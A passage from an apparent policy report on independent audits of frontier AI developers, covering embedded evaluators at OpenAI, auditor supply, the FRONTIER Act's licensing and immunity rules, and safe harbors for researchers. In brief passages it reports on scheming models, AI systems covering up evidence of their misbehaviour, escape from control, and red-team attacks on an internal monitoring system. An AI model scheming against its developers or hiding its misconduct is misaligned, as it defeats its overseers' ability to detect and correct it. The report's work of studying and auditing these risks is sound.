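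OpenAI's terms are much narrower. The six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months and study whether models try to undermine their own controls. They may interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. None of the four groups can read the company's internal chat, according to Von Arx. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams.

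OpenAI made some useful concessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavorable, though it can still withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement and how much this weakens the conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the deal. This right is valuable because refusing too often will at least make a company look bad, but readers still can't tell whether the company withheld evidence to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

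OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. After his dismissal, Korbak wrote that the company was quietly abandoning Altman's promise. The published terms give assessors much less access than an employee has.

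The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The nearest thing to such a check is an eight-week or so follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would examine how test results influence the decision to release a model.

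## Audit capacity: people, money, computing power and time

Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, according to thezvi, and Apollo Research's team of six leaves after four months. Even with an employee's access, teams this small could examine only a small part of a company with thousands of staff.

Audit capacity is the number of audits of a given depth that auditors can complete while their findings still matter. The definition includes depth because ten quick reviews can't replace one thorough audit, and timing because findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its models and software. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out on October 20 and November 5, according to METR's list of updates. A delay of two or three months does little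 harm to findings about how a company makes decisions, because those practices change slowly, but it is far too long for findings needed to decide whether to release a model.

### What limits the number of audits

An audit takes skilled people, secure places to work, computing power, testing tools and enough time before a release. The scarcest of these limits how many audits can be done. An auditor with staff for ten audits but early access to only two models can complete only two audits before release, even if it hires more people.

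Few people have the combination of skills these audits require. Someone who audits the risk of losing control of a model has to run experiments on it, notice when it cheats, and judge whether the company's argument follows from its evidence. The work is also getting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when testers move from a model to a system, and more again when they move to a group of agents.

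Security takes time and money that auditors could otherwise spend on the audit itself. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and attackers later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes that they reached no sensitive information. Auditors can avoid storing a developer's secrets by working in its offices, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers require this for compliance audits and restrict note-taking. Working this way is safer but slower. Some questions, such as whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, may also require auditors to hold government security clearances, which can take many months to obtain.

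Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes shortages of computing power, tools and time. Testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large test. Some now get days to test instead of weeks. The tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He says one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers sell them, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

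Developers could relieve some of these shortages cheaply, since they control the connections and the release dates. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. Starting outside tests during training would ease the rush before each launch but add to the total work.

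### How many auditors there are

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The new commitments are more than four times that amount, although they may cover several years. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its website lists about two dozen technical staff apart from its leaders.

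Money may be the bigger problem for other evaluators. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. Few organizations could afford to follow that rule. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

METR's list of updates shows eight reviews, model evaluations and security exercises from March to early November 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report* and the Hugging Face investigation bring the total to ten. This is a lot for such a small staff, but most of the ten covered a single model, one section of a report or one company's monitoring. METR has been doing fewer model evaluations as it moves to deeper work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025 and only two from 2026. An evaluator can therefore produce fewer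 reports even as its funding and usefulness grow.

Apollo Research divides its staff among several kinds of work. It studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations have become the second priority of its scheming research, behind studying how scheming will arise in future models. The company also sells software that monitors coding agents, and it has a policy team. It had three people in its San Francisco office in May and aimed to have more than ten there by year's end. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* shows that it still assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July, but the six people now at OpenAI are probably a large part of its capacity for such work.

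Other organizations could add less audit capacity than they appear to. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, but it mostly tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Accenture and the large accounting firms have many people who can examine records and interview staff, but most of them would have to learn to recognize a dangerous test result. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, but neither audits whole companies.

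No public count of qualified auditors exists. A generous guess is that the specialist organizations have 80 people who could do the technical part of a deep audit, and that they could spend half their time on it, since most of them also do research. That would be equivalent to 40 full-time auditors.

### How many auditors a mandate would require

A mandate requires D × A × P × W ÷ 44 full-time auditors, where D is the number of developers it covers, A is the number of assessments each developer gets per year, P is the number of people on each assessment team, and W is the number of weeks an assessment takes. 44 is a reasonable estimate of the weeks an auditor works in a year, after holidays and training.

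If six developers were large enough to need a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act, which calls for at least two assessment reports a year, they would need at least 12 assessments a year between them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI offers a rough guide to the work involved. Six people take about 17 weeks to study one topic, whether models could secretly work against the company. A full assessment would also have to cover subjects such as biological weapons, security and the company's governance, so it might take four such teams, or 24 people. Twelve assessments would then require 4,896 person-weeks a year, or 111 full-time auditors.

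The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they are in the example.

| Assumption | Range | Full-time auditors required |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 4 to 10 | 74 to 185 |
| Assessments of each developer per year | 2 to 4 | 111 to 223 |
| Weeks per assessment | 6 to 26 | 39 to 170 |
| People per team | 6 to 40 | 28 to 185 |

Team size matters most, because nobody has settled how much an adequate assessment has to cover. The 40 auditors in the earlier guess could already do all the work if six people are enough for an assessment, but only about a third of it if 24 are needed.

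Compliance audits would add much less. If ten developers each had one audit a year, and each audit took five people eight weeks, they would need about nine full-time auditors, many of whom could come from ordinary audit firms. This makes the new Illinois law, SB 315, fairly realistic. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

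A federal duty to assess whether safeguards are adequate could easily take effect before there are enough auditors. Going from 40 auditors to 111 would take about four years if their number grew by 30% a year, or about 18 months if it doubled every year. If the duty began after one year of 30% growth, the 52 auditors could complete five of the 12 assessments properly and finish the rest late, or complete all 12 with teams of 11 instead of 24.

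Developers, auditors and officials would all be tempted to accept the smaller teams so that they could meet the deadline. The bill sets a minimum frequency for assessments but no minimum depth, so a shortage would probably lead to shallow audits more often than missing ones, and few outsiders would notice. IVOs would have to report anything that limited their ability to assess a developer thoroughly, which might include a lack of staff. The Under Secretary could make shallow audits easier to spot by also requiring each report to state how many hours specialists in each subject had worked.

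### Ways to increase the supply

The quickest way for a lead auditor to fill gaps in its expertise is to hire specialists for parts of the job, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This could start within months, because organizations such as SecureBio already do specialist reviews, and the main extra work would be coordination. Under the FRONTIER Act, subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO that hired them. The IVO would still sign off on the whole assessment, so it would need someone who could recognize a poor biology review. Subcontracting also makes better use of existing specialists but doesn't add new ones, so if three IVOs hired the same biology laboratory, all three would depend on a single auditor of biological risk.

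A consortium with accounting and security firms would bring in more people. Accountants know how to sample records and trace a decision through a company, and security firms know how to break into networks. If they did half the work in the example above, the number of AI specialists required would fall from 111 to about 56. Large firms could probably assemble teams within a year, but they would charge high fees. A famous firm's name could also lead readers to trust a report more than the firm's knowledge of AI justifies, or the firm could overrule a small partner to keep the client happy. The specialists should sign their own findings, and the report should include any disagreement between the partners.

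Training new auditors would take longer, perhaps one to two years for someone who already does AI research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR has hired people from top PhD programs. Such people are few, and AI companies want them too. Training also reduces capacity at first. If each trainee took up a fifth of an experienced auditor's time, 40 trainees would occupy the equivalent of eight of the 40 existing auditors full-time.

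Short exercises would be a good way to train academics. In one that METR reported in October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A university researcher could join such a pair for a few weeks' salary. But universities reward publications, and a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have little to publish. Academics with only this training might run the tests well but hesitate to challenge a company's explanation of the results.

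Public money can pay for training and tools that no single auditor would fund. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) planned an £11 million innovation fund, a code of ethics and a skills framework. The program covers AI assurance in general, so frontier auditing may get only a small share. METR already receives some funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and does contract work for the European AI Office. Grants may take years to produce experienced auditors, and a new government can cancel the funding. Grants could also lower quality if officials judged success by the number of people trained or audits completed.

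Shared tools are available sooner. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of tests, to others, including at least one government unit. MINT Lab reports that AVERI and Google DeepMind have tried out a way to test a model without letting Google see the evaluator's prompts. This could keep an expensive test useful for longer, because a developer can't train its models on questions it hasn't seen. Shared tools cost less than having each auditor build its own, though somebody has to maintain them. An error in a shared tool would mislead every auditor who used it, so auditors should confirm important results by another method.

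### Using AI to audit AI

AI could increase audit capacity more than any of these measures, and auditors can use it now for the price of the computing power. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. A program can check every hour whether a safeguard is still on, which no team of people would do.

Automating an auditor's judgment is much riskier. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. In their report, the investigators also rated the agents' judgment and reliability significantly worse than human researchers'.

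Auditors can partly check an AI reviewer by sampling. Suppose it judges 10,000 records harmless, and people then read 300 of them, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours. If they find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are harmful, because if 1% were harmful, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But that could still leave nearly 100 harmful records, and a single one could describe an escape. Sampling is therefore good for finding common mistakes but can easily miss the rare, serious events that frontier auditors care about most. The auditors could also mix known examples of misbehavior into the records and count how many the AI catches, although it might catch those and still miss a kind that nobody had thought of.

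None of these checks helps if the records are false. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehavior. It wants developers to protect the tools that log model activity as carefully as other critical security systems. Auditors who save time by using AI should spend some of it checking whether the logs are complete.

### The capacity trigger in the FRONTIER Act

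The FRONTIER Act is written to avoid creating a duty that nobody can fulfill. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, no developer has to hire an IVO until the Under Secretary has licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The largest developers then have one year to do so. A company that reaches the size threshold later has at least 90 days from the date it reaches it.

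All six developers in the example would have a year to hire an IVO once the first licensed one had a free team, even if it could take only one client. The bill's section on IVOs makes no exception for a developer that can't find one, and the penalty for not having one is up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General would probably not sue a company that had honestly tried to hire one, but the threat of a penalty might push developers to hire any IVO with an opening, even a weak one.

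The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for issuing the first license. An official who opposed the assessments could therefore delay them indefinitely by finding fault with every applicant. It would be better for Congress to phase in the duty to be assessed, tying the number of developers covered to the number of full assessments that licensed IVOs can carry out and beginning with the developers whose models pose the greatest risk. Developers not yet covered could undergo a government review or a narrower audit. A fixed deadline for covering every developer would stop officials from using the shortage of audit capacity to keep postponing it.

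The bill's yearly compliance audits would start one year after enactment, whether or not enough auditors existed. This is a smaller risk because these audits require fewer AI specialists, but the audits could draw some of the same people away from preparing to become IVOs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs are licensed, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent the IVOs are of the industry. The newsletter writer amuse calls the report useful but late, because it would describe a concentrated market only after one had formed.

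The GAO's first report is due a year after enactment. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first license took another three months, the duty to hire an IVO would begin about 21 months after enactment, so Congress would have about nine months to act on the report. The report's contents are a bigger weakness than its timing. The bill asks the GAO to recommend ways to make IVOs more independent, but not ways to increase their number, and the report wouldn't cover the compliance auditors. In this example, the first report would also be based on only three months of licensed activity. Amuse's proposal to publish waiting times would give Congress and the developers more current information.

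### The risks of relying on a few auditors

Queues can become long even when there are just enough auditors for all the work. If jobs reach a team at irregular times and vary in length, the average wait is roughly T × u ÷ (1 − u), where T is the average length of an audit and u is the share of time the team is busy. If audits average eight weeks, the average wait is eight weeks when the team is busy half the time and 72 weeks when it is busy 90% of the time. Officials can prevent much of this waiting by scheduling routine assessments in advance, but incidents are unpredictable. Auditors therefore need some spare staff, and clients or governments have to pay for their idle time.

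Amuse fears that large companies will keep the few auditors on retainer while a laboratory with 12 engineers runs out of money waiting. The FRONTIER Act would spare that laboratory, since even the compliance audits apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would equal about 0.3% of its yearly AI spending. The wait could be a bigger barrier than the fee, because auditors would prefer big clients with regular work. Regulators could require IVOs to reserve some places for developers they have not assessed before.

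Amuse also suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one auditor to another, so that they don't have to repeat a year of work when they change auditors. This would save scarce staff time and make it easier to leave a poor auditor. The new auditor would still have to repeat some tests, because it could otherwise inherit the previous auditor's mistakes.

A few organizations already do much of the in-depth evaluation. METR has worked on assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR and Apollo both evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that works with several developers can compare them, but its blind spots will probably affect its work at all of them.

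Concentration also makes it harder to punish bad auditors. Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, which left four giant accounting firms. Three years later, KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million rather than go to trial, partly because they feared destroying another of the four. If three IVOs each served two of the six largest AI developers, closing one would leave the other two with three clients each instead of two. With ten IVOs of equal size, closing one would add only about a ninth to the workload of each of the others.

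The FRONTIER Act's mandatory license revocations would make this dilemma worse, because an official who couldn't do without an IVO might avoid making the finding that triggers revocation. A power to ban an IVO from taking new clients, or to transfer its current clients to another auditor, would be easier to use. Each IVO should also have to keep its files in a form that a rival can take over and, if it loses its license, let its staff join that rival immediately.

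## Auditors' own liability and legal protection

A lawsuit could put an auditor out of business without any official deciding whether the industry needed it. Courts have little experience with AI audits, so older cases about accountants and product certifiers are the best guide to how they would treat one.

### Who could sue

A developer can sue its auditor for breach of contract if the auditor leaks a trade secret or does the work badly. It could also respond to a critical report by suing for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Truth is a complete defense, and in the United States a well-known company would probably have to prove that the auditor knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An honest auditor should therefore win, but it would have to pay lawyers during the case.

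People who relied on an audit report could sue the auditor for negligent misrepresentation. For example, a hospital might buy a model because an auditor carelessly reported that it was secure, then lose money when hackers broke in. An investor or an insurer could make a similar claim.

People harmed by an audited model have probably never read the audit report. They would sue for negligence and would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injury. Causation would be hard to prove, because the developer might have released the model even after an unfavorable report. But many of these cases would depend on whether the auditor owed any duty to a stranger.

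### What accountants owe to outsiders

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 numbered copies without asking who would see them. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the importer was insolvent. An employee of the importer had written $706,843 of fictitious sales into the ledger, and the 17 invoices for those sales had no shipping numbers. A junior accountant included the entry in the total, expecting someone to check it later, but apparently nobody did.

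Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on a certified balance sheet before lending to Stern. It lost money when Stern went bankrupt, and a jury ordered the accountants to pay it about $187,600. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931), chief judge of New York's highest court, agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but ruled that the accountants had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. He reasoned that otherwise a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

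EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* explains that the accountants could still be liable to outsiders for fraud. For Cardozo, fraud included pretending to know something one doesn't. An AI auditor who states as fact that a safeguard was switched on, without having checked, could therefore face greater liability than one who gives a mistaken opinion.

Cardozo also distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had to repay a buyer of beans after certifying the wrong weight, because the weighers had known who would use the certificate and why. Later courts have built on this distinction. New York's 1985 test, described in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, lets an outsider sue only if its relationship with the accountant is close to a contract. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), available on Stanford's SCOCAL database, California's Supreme Court was a little more generous,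 allowing a negligent misrepresentation claim by someone who relied on the report in a transaction the auditor meant to influence. An AI auditor who wrote a report to help a particular hospital chain choose a model could owe that chain a duty in California, but would probably owe none to a stranger who found the report online.

These cases concern lost money. Physical injury is different because, as Cardozo acknowledged, a manufacturer may owe a duty of care to users it has no contract with. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. *Ultramares* may therefore offer an AI auditor little protection against claims by people a model injures.

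### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German company, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP under European rules, which rely on private certifiers called notified bodies. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, the certificate helped PIP sell its implants in more than 60 countries. Many of the implants later ruptured or leaked.

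TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, which meant hundreds of women had to repay their damages.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies, which certify devices, need not routinely test products or examine business records, but must investigate if they have evidence that a device may break the rules. Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the judgment did more to define the certifiers' role than to settle whether TÜV, the certifier in the case, was liable.

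National courts then disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In February 2021 a court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges thought TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made. Three months later a Paris court also found TÜV negligent in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). But TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) points out that the court rejected the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006. France's highest court confirmed TÜV's liability in 2023. German courts, by contrast, dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and TÜV Rheinland's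 *PIP breast implants* (2023) adds that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts rejected claims too.

In January 2026, as the litigation continued, a court in Toulon awarded 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Their lawyer expects more rulings over the next two years, EFE reported.

The most useful lesson of the PIP case for AI auditors is that comparing a manufacturer's gel purchases with its output takes little effort and can expose a fraud that a factory tour would miss. An AI auditor could similarly compare the computing power a developer paid for with the training runs it disclosed. TÜV maintains that it could not have detected PIP's fraud, but the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns certifiers that a client's fraud may not protect them if a thorough inspection would have found it. The public will probably also assume that an auditor has examined the model, even if it examined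 only the developer's procedures.

### Too much liability or too little

Brundage and colleagues warn that liability may drive small auditors away from the most dangerous systems. Lawsuits that don't follow a catastrophe may be more likely to do this than those that do.

An auditor might charge $500,000 and have a 1-in-10,000 chance of carelessly missing a flaw that does $10 billion of harm. Its expected liability would be $1 million, twice its fee, but it can't lose more than it has. If it has only $5 million, its expected loss is $500. A large firm with $5 billion would expect to lose $500,000, its entire fee. The large firm therefore has more reason to refuse the work, although a small auditor's owners and staff might still fear losing everything.

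The same limit weakens the incentive to be careful. If another $100,000 of testing would halve the chance of missing the flaw, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm to the public. It would reduce the large firm's expected liability by $250,000, but the small auditor's by only $250.

Small auditors have more to fear from ordinary lawsuits. If there is a 5% chance that a developer will sue and cost the auditor $3 million in legal fees, the expected cost is $150,000, nearly a third of the fee. The auditor could avoid most of this risk by writing a less critical report, so protecting auditors from such suits would make them more honest. Protection from claims by the victims of a catastrophe would mainly help large firms.

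### What the FRONTIER Act's immunity covers

The FRONTIER Act would do almost the reverse. The bill went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, section 5(q) would make a licensed IVO immune from "all claims for loss" connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three kinds of incident, each subject to the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion: a model helps to create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If an IVO carelessly missed a flaw that seriously injured people, they could sue it for carelessness under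 ordinary law if there were 40 of them, but not if there were 60.

The definition covers only foreseeable risks. The injured person usually has to show that harm was foreseeable, but here the IVO would want to show it in order to claim immunity. That would be awkward if its report had never mentioned the risk.

Immunity from "all claims" would also block claims by the developer. A developer that had paid for a thorough assessment could not recover its losses in a catastrophe from the IVO, even if the IVO had broken its contract. But the immunity would not cover the lawsuits most likely to make an IVO soften its report, those by developers whose share price fell because of an honest finding, since no catastrophe would have happened.

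The condition for immunity requires only that the IVO held a license at the time of the assessment, regardless of the assessment's quality. The IVO would keep its immunity even if the Under Secretary revoked the license a month later for obsolete methods.

The one exception would let people who suffer serious physical injury, or representatives of those injured or killed, sue in federal court if the IVO's willful misconduct caused the harm. Property loss alone would never be enough. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the resulting cyberattack cost hospitals $5 billion without injuring anyone, the hospitals could recover nothing from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting important facts, but its fines for violating this part of the act apply only to developers. Prosecutors could still charge an IVO under the general law against lying to federal officials, because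 the immunity from claims for loss doesn't extend to crimes.

The injured person would have to prove both the misconduct and its effect by "clear and convincing evidence". Most civil cases require showing only that a claim is more likely true than not. The higher standard has no exact number, but lawyers often put it at around 75%. At that threshold, an injured person would lose if the evidence made it 65% likely that an IVO had deliberately concealed a test result. An IVO would also have a complete defense if it had acted consistently with its obligations under the bill and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations.

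Victims would also struggle to obtain evidence. The bill would delay discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents, until the IVO had had the opportunity to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. But the proof of willful misconduct would mostly be in the IVO's files. The public version of its report could contain redactions, and the government's copy would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Victims might have to wait for a whistleblower, a prosecutor or a congressional inquiry. Some delay is reasonable, since discovery is expensive and the files could help someone build a weapon. A better rule would let the judge privately read a few central documents before deciding whether to dismiss the case.

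### The emergency law it borrows from

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. This law lets the US health secretary protect those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and devices from most lawsuits during a public health emergency. It has covered COVID-19 vaccines, for example.

Under the PREP Act, misconduct is willful only if the person acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. The Act specifies that this standard is harder to meet than recklessness. Under such a standard, an auditor who skipped a biological-weapons test to meet a deadline, knowing the danger, might escape liability because the purpose was only to finish on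 time.

Such broad protection is easier to justify in emergency medicine than in auditing. When people are dying of a new disease, the government wants manufacturers to act before they have resolved every doubt. An auditor's job is largely to raise doubts, and a careless audit may be worse than none if it makes people trust a dangerous model.

The PREP Act also created a fund to compensate people seriously injured by the protected products, without requiring them to prove fault. The fund has paid only a small share of COVID-19 claims, so it is a poor substitute for a lawsuit, but the FRONTIER Act has no such fund. PREP Act immunity also depends on an official declaration that specifies the threat, the products and the period covered, whereas an IVO's immunity would apply to every licensed assessment indefinitely.

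Fathom (2026) praises the government's power to revoke an IVO's license, but using it would not pay for anyone's medical care.

### Who is left out

The FRONTIER Act gives no immunity to the third parties who would audit developers' compliance with their frameworks each year. If one of them carelessly reported that a developer had run a promised test, ordinary state law would decide whether anyone could sue. Compliance auditors need less protection than IVOs because their work is easier, but the difference in immunity could distort the market. An IVO that also did the compliance audit might claim that its immunity covered both jobs, since that immunity covers all claims connected with a catastrophe involving a model the IVO had assessed. An unlicensed rival could not make that argument. Developers might then give both jobs to the same firm, and fewer people would check each company.

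Subcontractors are less clearly protected. A biology laboratory that did part of an assessment would "stand in the place" of the IVO and take on its obligations, but the bill doesn't clearly extend the immunity to it. After a catastrophe, victims who couldn't sue the IVO might sue the laboratory. The bill also doesn't mention the IVO's employees, such as the partner who signs the report, whereas the PREP Act expressly protects employees. Congress could settle both questions in a sentence. If it doesn't, cautious specialists may refuse to take part.

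### Narrower protections

A cap on damages gives an auditor partial protection. Under German law, for example, the auditor of a listed company owes that company at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, but there is no limit for gross negligence. A cap would encourage large firms to enter the AI audit market, but it would also give them less reason to pay for extra tests. It would do little for a small auditor whose assets are below the cap.

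Requiring auditors to carry insurance, as European law does for notified bodies, ensures that some money is available to pay for harm. It also gives insurers a reason to examine auditors' methods and charge careless firms more. This incentive works best for moderate losses. If a $100,000 set of tests halves a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm, it reduces the expected loss by $100,000 for an insurer that covers the full amount, but by only $25,000 for an uninsured auditor with $5 million. If the tests instead halved a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, they would save the insurer only $2,500 on average, even under a $50 million policy, so auditors would still need inspectors to keep them careful.

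Immunity could instead depend on whether the work met published standards, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They reject blanket immunity and would require auditors to show, in a dispute, that they had met the conditions. This rewards good work more directly than a license does. But a weak standard would protect weak audits, and auditors wouldn't know how to earn the protection until somebody writes detailed standards.

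The narrowest option is to bar only lawsuits by the audited developer over findings the auditor reached in good faith. The developer could still sue if the auditor leaked secrets or knowingly published something false. Victims would keep all their rights, and auditors would have less reason to soften a report.

The table shows the most that victims could collect from the auditor or its insurer under each option. It assumes that a careless audit, with a fee of $500,000, contributes to $2 billion of harm in a catastrophe covered by the FRONTIER Act.

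| Protection | Small auditor with $5 million | Large firm with $5 billion | Harm left uncovered by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $2 billion | Whatever the auditor can't afford |
| FRONTIER Act immunity | Nothing | Nothing | All of it |
| Cap of ten times the fee | $5 million | $5 million | Everything above the cap |
| Required insurance of $50 million | $55 million | $2 billion | Whatever exceeds the insurance and the auditor's assets |
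| Immunity if the work met published standards | Nothing if it did, otherwise $5 million | Nothing if it did, otherwise $2 billion | All of it, if the standard was too weak to prevent the mistake |
| Protection only from the developer's suits | $5 million | $2 billion | Whatever the auditor can't afford |

None of these options creates a liability gap if the developer is liable for the harm and can afford to pay. A gap arises when the developer also avoids liability, most obviously by persuading a court that it took reasonable care because a licensed IVO had approved its safeguards. If the IVO had been careless but was immune, the victims could not recover damages from either company. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity, but its protection for IVOs makes this outcome possible. Even without any legal protection, a partial gap can arise if neither company has enough money to cover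 the harm.

The best combination would probably be to protect auditors from lawsuits by the developer and require them to carry insurance. If large firms still refused the work, legislators could cap auditors' liability for honest mistakes at well above the insured amount, with no cap for reckless ones. Developers could also agree to pay any claims that outsiders bring against their auditors. Victims could then collect from a richer company, but the auditor would depend even more on its client.

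### Safe harbors for outside researchers

Many researchers test AI models through ordinary accounts, without a contract with the developer. Their work can look like misuse, because the simplest way to find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack is to ask it. Brundage and colleagues say that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action for testing a model or publishing the results.

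In late 2023 the image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist who had shown that its software could reproduce scenes from well-known films. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two commitments by AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbor would stop companies from suing researchers who tested in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer reach the model.

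The idea came from cybersecurity, where many companies publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow them. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

AI developers have adopted part of this system. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws under their disclosure rules, and Anthropic has paid invited researchers to look for ways around its safeguards. These programs are useful, but the company decides which flaws qualify and whom to invite. No program might cover a researcher studying whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have permission by contract, but that permission doesn't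 cover outside researchers, such as a graduate student using a $20 subscription.

Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors to protect researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions if they follow responsible disclosure practices, don't take or misuse sensitive information, and don't break other laws. Without waiting for legislation, developers could publish explicit permission to test, accept reports about many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

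Protecting researchers is hard because criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted organizations vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vouching is quicker but could exclude people without a university post, while an appeal helps researchers only after they have lost time. Developers could offer both, and require a contract and a secure workplace for tests involving biological weapons.

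The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious safety incidents to the government confidentially, but it wouldn't protect the researcher who discovered one from account suspension or financial liability. A safe harbor for researchers would also carry less risk of a liability gap than immunity for IVOs, because a researcher's tests don't certify that a model is safe. The developer would remain responsible for flaws in its models, and a researcher who published a working attack before the developer could fix the problem could still be liable for the damage.

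## Developer liability and the legal weight of an audit

Auditors and outside researchers can find a flaw in a model, but only the developer can fix it. The prospect of paying for harm gives the developer a reason to fix flaws and to want audits that find them early. But if a favorable audit lets the developer avoid paying, the public may be less safe than with no audit.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

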